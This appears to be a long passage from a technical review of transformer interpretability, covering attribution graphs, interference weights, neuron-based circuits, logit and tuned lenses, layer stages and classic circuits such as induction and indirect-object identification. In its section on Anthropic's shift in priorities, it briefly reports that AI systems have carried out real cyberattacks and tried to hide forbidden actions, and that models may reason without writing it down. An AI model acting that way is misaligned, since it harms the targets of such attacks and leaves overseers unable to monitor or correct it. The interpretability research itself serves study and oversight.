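| Constant term (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |

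The score is 4.5, and one pair contributes two thirds of it. If the best competing position scores 2.5, the head gives "Sally" $e^{2} \approx 7$ times as much attention as the competitor. Without the aunt-or-uncle feature, the score drops to 1.2 and the competitor gets nearly four times as much attention as "Sally".

Kamath and colleagues found something like this in the real model. The heads that copied "Sally" attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features, only at the point where these heads checked for them, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the remaining heads' attention, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

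An analyst also has to know which heads to examine, which is hard with transcoders because an edge between features several layers apart can pass through any sequence of heads. In GPT-2 small, an edge can cross each layer in 13 ways (through one of the 12 heads or past them all), so there are 371,293 routes across five layers, before counting token positions. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and splits into a share for each head. However, edges through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, and keeping them linear was the reason for using transcoders.

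A plain feature graph would have missed their most surprising case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information flowed to the colour word from broadly similar features on "banana", but different attention heads carried it. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it didn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. They could change "Yes" to "No" by turning up one "red" feature and turning down one "yellow" feature, only in the inputs that determined where these heads attended. The same heads behaved in the same way on "18+5=23" and "18+6=23".

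Query-key attributions explain the score for one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on the scores for the other positions. The method computes attributions for those scores too, but an analyst has to search them by hand for a feature that kept the head from attending elsewhere. Error nodes also remain a problem. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues traced the choice of B to "correct answer" features on "1945", but error nodes hid most of what had activated those features.

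### Interference weights

Each of these graphs describes one prompt. A single graph that covered all prompts would be more useful, and it could perhaps be built from virtual weights, each of which is here the dot product of the vector one feature writes and the vector another reads. But the residual stream has to carry millions of features in a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles, and unrelated features can have nonzero virtual weights. For example, three unit vectors spread evenly in a plane have a dot product of −0.5 with one another.

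The result is *interference weights*, which join features that never interact in practice or whose interaction doesn't help the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked the virtual weights in the 18-layer model against about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. A diagram showing only the strongest weights would therefore still include these connections.

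Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) give an example of an interference weight in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the weight are ordinary tokens rather than learned features, so a poor dictionary can't be the cause.

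They scored weights in two ways. *Helpfulness* is how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight, and it is negative for a harmful one. It is slow to compute for most kinds of weight. *Effectiveness* is a cheaper estimate of how much the weight changes the output probabilities at all:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit and the variance uses the model's own probabilities $p$. A weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 scores ½ × 2² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the token's probability is 0.001, the same weight scores about 0.002. This is how "utions" can have the largest weight and hardly matter, because other paths have already voted it down.

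Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights raised the loss far more. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, though, the largest weights were also among the most helpful.

These units don't give a readable graph of the whole model. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that better units would help more than better filtering.

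Graphs are also easier to read when they cover a narrower subject. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most of the virtual weights once they kept only the features active on two-digit addition. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together also removes many meaningless connections, but it hides real inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active alongside it.

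### Neurons or learned features?

By late 2026, more and more researchers doubted that the learned features were necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through MLP neurons directly. In November, Goodfire, an interpretability company, published two essays making the general case for this doubt.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata helped find the original example of superposition, in which an image model's car feature seemed to be hidden among dog neurons, but now says that nothing in the network reads the car feature back out of those neurons. Cammarata also retrained the old image model with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret before, and now 99–100% were. On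 this account, a neuron with several jobs usually started with one and then took on related ones. For example, one language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then learned "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About another 7% have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

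*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This matters because a graph of neurons is readable only if most of them can be left out.

The case against rests partly on Ameisen and colleagues' own comparison. On their measures of interpretability and reconstruction, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons with the weak activations removed. But they used an 18-layer research model and automatic scoring methods from before 2025, and they expected graphs of raw neurons to yield plenty of insight. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds Goodfire's work well thought through but notes that nobody outside the leading labs can check whether it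 applies to those labs' unpublished architectures.

Neurons' outputs add up exactly to the output of the MLP block, whether or not the neurons are interpretable, so the graph needs no error nodes and no replacement model that might work differently from the original. Using neurons also requires no extra training. However, the step from one neuron to the next is nonlinear, so edges between neurons need an approximation such as RelP, which can be wrong in the ways described earlier. Interference also remains, because all neurons read from and write to the same narrow residual stream, so even a neuron with one clear function can have large, useless weights to other neurons.

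In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. Someone whose model has no published dictionary can therefore reasonably start with neurons. If a good dictionary exists, it makes sense to check the share of error nodes first and try neurons if that share is high.

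### Labelling nodes automatically

Every unit in a graph needs a label, whatever its type, and there are too many for people to label by hand. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable, though these can also be wrong. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit, one feature is active when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9. After reading the texts that activated it, the researchers first thought it represented sums ending in 5, which confuses a step in the calculation with its result. They noticed the mistake only because addition is simple enough to plot a feature's response to all 10,000 pairs of numbers, which isn't possible for a feature about refusals.

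Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and then write the descriptions. Given only a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though even a vague label could do well on this test. In a harder test, a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token from its description, and the predictions replaced the real values. This repaired 73% of the ablation damage that such a substitution could repair at best. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly but are less informative about weak activations, so a label in a diagram may be least reliable on a prompt where the node is only slightly active.

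### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, the team that developed attribution graphs announced that it had largely moved on from trying to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

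One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less dependable way of catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These reasons explain the urgency but aren't evidence that the graphs were wrong. Explaining one decision doesn't require a map of the whole network, and a graph of a single prompt may still help, provided that the error nodes and frozen attention don't hide the relevant part of the computation.

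## Finding the layer where a specialised representation forms

People often use these diagrams to find the layer where a model works out, for example, that the capital of Italy is Rome. More than one layer can be a correct answer. A component may write "Rome" into the residual stream in a form that nobody can decode until a few layers later. Other components may not read it until later still, if at all, and the model's answer may not depend on it. Most diagrams show only one of these events, so an analyst has to test for each separately.

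| Event | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome" becomes readable | Decode the stream after every layer and find where "Rome" first ranks near the top | Whether the model uses it |
| A component writes it | Multiply each component's output by the unembedding matrix and see which ones raise "Rome" over "Paris" | Whether an earlier component wrote it in another form |
| Later positions read it | Patch the stream at the position that holds it, one layer at a time, and find where the patch stops affecting other positions | Which components did the reading |
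| The output depends on it | Patch the stream at the suspected layer and measure the change in the answer | Whether the model has a backup |

The first two tests observe the model without intervening on it. The second, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls direct logit attribution, measures separately the components that the first adds together. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats a decodable state as evidence that the residual stream represents that state, but not that the model uses it, and pairs such readings with interventions.

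The final patch needs a second prompt of the same length, such as one about the capital of France. The analyst copies the stream at the last position from the Italy run into the France run and measures how much of the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" this restores. If a patch after layer 14 does nothing and a patch after layer 16 restores most of the difference, the answer reached that position in layer 15 or 16. Patching those layers' attention and MLP outputs separately shows which output added it. High recovery near the last layer means little, because copying the whole final stream always restores the answer completely.

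Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, ran a patch of this kind on Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer model. While the model answered a question with options A to D, they replaced its residual stream with one from a run in which it was judging a sentence as positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The switch came close to the layer where a decoder had first ranked the valid options above all other tokens. In this case, the representation became readable at roughly the same depth as the output came to depend on it, though the two often happen at different layers.

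### What the logit lens can and can't read

The usual decoder is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's own last step to the stream after layer $l$:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^{(l)})\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the final normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. It requires no training, and a single run of the model gives a reading for every layer and position.

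The lens decodes a middle layer as if it stored an answer along the same directions as the last layer, which is often false early in the model. Suppose the stream after layer 10 is (0, 2) for prompts about Italy and (0, −2) for prompts about France. The logit of "Rome" is the first coordinate and the logit of "Paris" is its negative. The lens gives both cities a logit of 0, although the second coordinate already distinguishes the two countries. If an MLP block in layer 20 copies the second coordinate into the first, "Rome" will seem to form only in layer 20.

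A *tuned lens* corrects for this by learning a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer, and decoding $A_l x^{(l)} + b_l$ instead. Training brings each layer's decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on two 32-billion-parameter models. From the first layer, the tuned lens's top token matched the final prediction at about 20% of positions. The logit lens's top token almost never matched it until the last part of the model.

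But the trained lens can pick up information that the model never uses. In the example, it would read "Rome" from the second coordinate even if the model computed its answer another way. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) used the plain logit lens for a related reason. It measured how close each layer had come to a state from which the answer can be read directly, and a tuned lens compensates for the processing still to come.

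Many early readings are also common words. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the final output. Almost 80% of those early predictions changed later. To check that the tuned lens hadn't created the pattern, they trained another lens with a thousandth as many updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early layers. A "the" in the lower rows of a heatmap is therefore probably a prediction based on how common the word is.

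*PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token can rank first at layer 10 and disappear by the final layer, and that the model can use information that never ranks first.

### One word, several layers

Two studies of Llama 2-7B show how far apart the events can be. Both split words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, then looked for the layer where the model recombines the pieces.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) decoded the residual stream at the last token of each word. To recover the current word rather than the next one, they replaced the unembedding matrix in the logit lens with the input embeddings. The modified lens began to recover the original word reliably at layer 8, and its accuracy peaked at more than 80% around layer 15.

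In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used patching and found a much earlier layer. They scored each split word by the cosine similarity, at layer 30, between its last piece and the intact word. The split "po" + "or" scored 0.91 against "poor", while "err" + "or" scored only 0.48 against "error". Because the two words share their last piece, any difference between them at that position must have arrived through attention. Copying the output of layer 1's attention from successful words into failed ones closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. The same patch had an effect about eight times smaller on ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect wasn't just due to attention to the previous token.

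They then used pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". The attention patch now closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece, and the MLP block combines it with the second.

| Event in Llama 2-7B | Method | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention brings in the first piece | Patching the attention output | 1 |
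| The MLP block combines the pieces | Patching the MLP output | 1 |
| The stream holds enough to rebuild the word | Patching the stream, 80% of the gap closed | 2 |
| The word becomes readable | Logit lens with input embeddings | From 8, best around 15 |

Kaplan and colleagues used a different set-up, with up to five pieces per word and preceding text, but this probably explains only part of the difference in results, because even words in six pieces reached the 80% mark by layer 6 in Busigin and Pinter's experiments. The model seems to have most of what it needs long before the lens can decode the word. Kaplan and colleagues also found that, for 85% of the words they tested, an MLP block wrote an update that decoded as the whole word, and the word appeared in the stream only in a later layer. Decoding each component's output as well as the stream therefore gives an earlier and better estimate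 of where the representation forms.

### InTraVisTo's blended decoder

Choosing between the input embeddings and the unembedding matrix is a problem for any tool that draws every layer in one picture. In GPT-2 and Gemma the two are the same matrix. Llama and Mistral learn them separately, so their early layers make more sense when decoded with the input embeddings and their late layers when decoded with the unembedding matrix. *InTraVisTo* by default mixes the two according to depth:

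$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right) W_{\mathrm{in}}^{\top} + \frac{l}{L}\, W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Halfway up the two matrices count equally. At layer 29 of 32, the mixture is 9% input and 91% output. Users can also decode with each matrix separately and display whichever token gets the higher probability.

The blend works with any model without training, whereas a tuned lens must be trained for each one. But the blend can't recover information stored along directions that belong to neither matrix, like the second coordinate in the Rome example. In the middle layers, it also leaves the reader unsure whether a label names the token at that position or the one the model predicts next.

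### The reversed digits

The developers of InTraVisTo demonstrate the tool on a mistake. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to reverse 13843234, and it swapped two digits.

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | |
| Model's answer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 | |
| After injecting "8" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

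In the heatmap, the probability of each digit jumps between the middle and last layers. For the wrong sixth digit, the jump came one layer later and the final probability was lower than for the correct digits. The decoded attention outputs at that position weren't informative, but the MLP output in the fourth-last layer, around layer 29, decoded as "8", while the stream above it still decoded as "3". The developers guessed that the model had computed the right digit but failed to carry it to the output. They cited that MLP block's 1.7% share of the flow as evidence, but the other contributions in that layer started at only 1.8%.

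To test the guess, they replaced the "3" in the stream with an "8":

$$h' = h + (h \cdot e_{\mathrm{old}})\,(e_{\mathrm{new}} - e_{\mathrm{old}})$$

Here $h$ is the stream, and $e_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $e_{\mathrm{new}}$ are the embeddings of "3" and "8", scaled to length 1. The model then wrote 432348313. The sixth, seventh and eighth digits were right, but the model added a ninth where it should have stopped. (One caption in the paper gives the correct eight-digit number, but the text and the heatmap both show the extra "3".) At the ninth position, the reading was a line break in the lower layers and "3" from about the injection layer upwards. The developers suspect that the inserted vector, which the model would not have produced at that depth, disturbed later positions through attention.

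This supports only part of their hypothesis. The result shows that changing the late stream at this position changes the digit and that the model can carry on correctly from there, but not that the model's own "8" was a nearly successful answer. If the stream is (5, 1), with "3" along the first axis and "8" along the second, the formula turns it into (0, 6), so the injected "8" is six times as strong as the model's own. An injected "7" might well have produced a 7. The "8" in the MLP output could also have been one of several candidates, particularly since the model wrote 8 as its next digit.

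A fairer test would amplify the update from the layer-29 MLP block on many numbers, without inserting anything new. Injecting a wrong digit would be a useful control.

In a larger study, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in letter counting. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Yet simple classifiers could read information about the letters from the early and middle layers. They traced the failure mainly to the MLP blocks in the last two layers, which lowered the correct answer's score.

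They call these components negative circuits. The range of models makes late suppression a plausible explanation for the digit case, but the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to nearly everything. An MLP block that promoted "1" would appear to suppress the right answer on two thirds of the prompts, even if it did nothing specific to counting.

### Heads that specialise in code, languages or arithmetic

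An analyst can compare a component's importance across different kinds of text instead of following one prompt up through the layers. Ferrando and Voita found the specialised heads in Llama 2-7B this way in 2024, using 1,000 sentences from each domain. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on general web text. Heads that mattered little in general were also important for code and non-English text, and each of the three domains had its own set.

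Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, but a few were active for only one of them. Ferrando and Voita suggest these might take part in the reasoning itself, and leave testing this to later work. They found no heads dedicated to a single language, perhaps because the training data contained too little text in each language.

To see what the specialised heads write, they split each head's combined output-value matrix into separate read and write directions:

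$$W_O W_V\, x = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

When the incoming stream $x$ matches the direction $u_i$, the head adds $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Multiplying $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix gives the tokens that $v_i$ promotes. In head 19.17, a code head, one direction promoted forms of "return" and another promoted "function" and "functions". In head 17.25, also a code head, one direction promoted names such as "filename" and "className", and others promoted terms related to Apple software ("iOS", "Xcode"), Java and Android. Head 13.17, one of the non-English heads, promoted "Sydney", "Queensland" and similar names, which doesn't look much like a language function.

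These lists show what a head can write, but not what it writes on a given prompt. Their sign is also arbitrary, since reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged. The reversal swaps the most promoted and most suppressed tokens, so the lists at both ends are worth checking.

These head numbers apply only to Llama 2, a model from 2023. Later work supports a related finding from the same study, that some heads in the lower layers merge the pieces of a word. In the same model, Busigin and Pinter found that three heads in layer 1 together closed 39% of the gap for split words. However, Datta and colleagues found no heads that specialised in moving information about letters in the newer models they studied. So far, "code head" describes only when a head is active. The obvious test of its function is to ablate 19.17 and see whether the model gets worse at predicting code but not ordinary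 text.

### Do all models go through the same stages?

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their accuracy after these changes, but losing the first layer was catastrophic. The paper proposed that models go through the same four stages of computation in the same order. If they do, an analyst would know roughly where to look for a representation before decoding anything.

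| Stage | Proposed job | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the context | Classifiers improve, but the logit lens stays far from the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak about 85% of the way up |
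| Residual sharpening | Remove unwanted candidates and leftover features | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that the averages may not describe any particular kind of token.

The first stage has the best support, because Busigin and Pinter confirmed it by intervention in twelve models. The stage took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2.

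*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) offers indirect support for two later stages. It compares the direction each MLP neuron reads with the direction it writes, again in twelve models. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen what they detected, which would suit feature engineering. Neurons in late layers tended more to remove it, which would suit residual sharpening. The comparison uses only the weights, so the link to the stages is a hypothesis.

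The evidence for the second stage looks weaker. It is mainly that the logit lens shows little progress there, and results from trained lenses suggest that this is partly a failure of the lens. Lombardo and colleagues used trained lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and saw predictions developing from the start. The share of positions where the model's final prediction already ranked first rose from 20% to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the layers. Some of those early matches must be lucky guesses of common words, since about a fifth of Pythia's frequent-word guesses were also right.

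They propose three phases instead. The model first gathers candidates, then spends about 59% of its depth choosing between them, and finally writes the winner in the form the unembedding matrix uses. In deeper models the middle phase was longer, while the other two kept nearly the same number of layers. When moving from a small model to a large one, an early event should therefore stay near the same layer number, and a late one near the same distance from the final layer. The count of three is less informative, because the method looks for one boundary in each half of the model and so always returns three phases.

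*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) instead divides the layers into mixing, embedding and refinement, and notes that Llama models can mix information across tokens heavily in their middle layers as well as early on. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) questions the attention evidence for the original four. Attention to the last five tokens declines gradually, with no clear boundary, and the decline may only mean that heads attend to a wider range of tokens. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma's changes may happen in several separate bands, and argues that this still fits its hypothesis of an interior stage, although a hypothesis that allows any number of interior bands is hard to disprove.

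The layer where a prediction forms depends at least as much on the kind of token as on the kind of model. Gupta and colleagues found that words like "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20. When Pythia answered a factual question with a three-token name, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, because each token makes the next one easier to predict. In an even clearer exception to the usual stages, Ferrando and Voita found that at the first full stop in a text, nearly all of Llama 2's components outside the first and last few layers contributed almost nothing. The stages are therefore useful for choosing which layers to patch first, but they don't show what happened at a particular position in a particular prompt.

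### Where planned words appear as models grow

A representation can also form at an unexpected position in the text. A model has to choose "an" over "a" before it writes "accountant", so representing the noun one token early would help. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for such cases using feature graphs of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a feature for a future word as planning only if it causes the model to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it.

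One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14B model, "accountant" features were active on "is" and fed into features for saying "an". This model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models fell in between, and had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the planning features. Setting them to zero made the models worse at "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on "a", the models' default. Boosting random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers kept all other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The features for saying "a" or "an" therefore seem to be a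 necessary step between the planning features and the output.

In a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, but they didn't use that number to choose the verb and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. Anthropic researchers earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a "rabbit" feature to shape a whole line ending in that word. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features at the end of the first line instead represented the rhyme's sound. Near the end of the second line, other features made the model attend back to that position and retrieve the sound. Replacing the sound features with those from another couplet made the 8B and 14B models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of around 60% for the 14B model.

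But with the new sound features still in place, the models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original line as from the altered one, so the altered wording didn't help lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forwards to the sound but show little sign of working backwards from it to choose the words before it. In a minority of the 14B model's couplets, they also found features for a specific word, such as "night" just before "in the night". An analyst would therefore find the sound of the rhyme at the end of the first line, but would have to look much closer to the end of the second for any features for the word.

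## Common shapes of transformer circuits

A few arrangements of nodes and edges recur in the circuits researchers trace. Recognising one gives an analyst a hypothesis and suggests which intervention would test it. But a shape's appearance depends partly on how the software draws the graph, and the same task can produce different shapes in different models.

### Induction: two heads in a chain

An induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B and later A again, the circuit makes B more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer model, where two attention heads were enough to form it.

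Take the sequence A B C D A. A *previous-token head* in an early layer copies each token's identity one position to the right, so the position of B also records that A came before it. In a later layer, the *induction head* at the last A compares "A" with these records instead of with the tokens themselves. Suppose a match adds 5 to the attention score and every other score is 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
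|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Record of the token before | none | A | B | C | D |
| Score | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The induction head copies B from position 2. Without the previous-token head, the induction head's scores would all be 0 and it would attend equally to all five positions.

In a component graph, the chain appears as an edge from an early head into the key of a later one. In an attention map of a repeated sequence, the induction head produces a diagonal stripe, because each token attends to the one that followed its earlier occurrence. The *induction score* measures that stripe. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes it on $N$ = 1,000 common tokens repeated in the same order:

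$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

Each term is the attention from the $k$-th token of the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

Elhage and colleagues used random tokens for the same purpose, since a model can't continue those by knowing which words usually go together.

Graphs with frozen attention omit the edge from the first A, and Elhage and colleagues point out that gradient methods can miss it when the head's softmax is saturated.

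Ablation experiments support the link between the two heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B four sums whose answers were all one too high, a pattern the model normally continues. When the researchers ablated the previous-token heads, the model returned almost completely to ordinary addition. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, and accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell from only 4% to zero.

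The evidence on the induction heads themselves is more mixed. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that zeroing all of them reduced two small Qwen2.5 models to chance on synthetic sequences, while zeroing random heads did little, but the 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ablated only the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and removed 3.6% to 63.7% of the benefit from repetition. The effect was smallest in GPT-2 large, presumably because other heads took over. MLP blocks also contribute. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in Pythia-70M, zeroing the MLP block in the top induction head's layer hurt copying more than zeroing the head.

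A model can also learn from its context without an induction circuit. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, where each state depended only on the previous one. With more than about 94 processes, the models developed induction heads, although those trained on moderately large sets later switched to memorising. With fewer, the models came to memorise the processes and used the context to identify the current one. In the fully developed memorising circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second layer's attention averages the pairs into one vector, and the last MLP block combines that vector with the current state. When the researchers patched in the averaged vector from another process, the model predicted according to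 that process.

In a diagram, the averaging circuit appears as many faint lines from the whole sequence, while an induction circuit would appear as a few strong ones. If attention is spread evenly over 256 positions, each line carries about 0.4% of it, so a 1% threshold could remove them all.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has three main stages. One set of heads detects that "John" occurs twice, another steers attention away from "John", and a third copies the remaining name.

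| Type of head | Number | Active at | Usually attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals the repetition |
| Suppression ("S-Inhibition") | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
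| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Replaces missing name movers |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |

A much simpler model shows why the stages are separate. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained a model with a single attention head on a simplified version of the task. The model gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, so it could copy names from the prompt but not select the correct one.

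Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching. When they patched the paths from the suppression heads into the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The edges into the suppression heads mostly carry a position rather than a name. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs that pointed to a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the suppression heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. A diagram that labelled these edges "John" would therefore be misleading.

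If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

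A diagram of the intact model can leave out its backup heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads copied "Mary" instead. Before the knockout, four of the eight backups already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and another seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

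The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and make the model less likely to predict it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, similarly found late features in graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active just before a word such as "Austin" but made that word less likely. The researchers suspect that these features regulate confidence but aren't sure of their role. Negative edges near the output are therefore common and don't by themselves suggest a mistake in the graph.

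### Fact recall: across from the subject

A fact-recall diagram often looks like a step. The path climbs through the MLP blocks at the subject's last token to the middle layers, then crosses to the last position through attention and continues up to the output. On "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the MLP blocks would add information about Lindgren at the end of the name, and attention heads would carry "Sweden" to "in".

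Two kinds of intervention support this. In one, researchers corrupt the subject and restore the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the mid-layer MLP blocks at the subject's last token raises the answer's probability the most. In the other, they stop the prompt's last position from attending to the subject, and the answer's probability falls.

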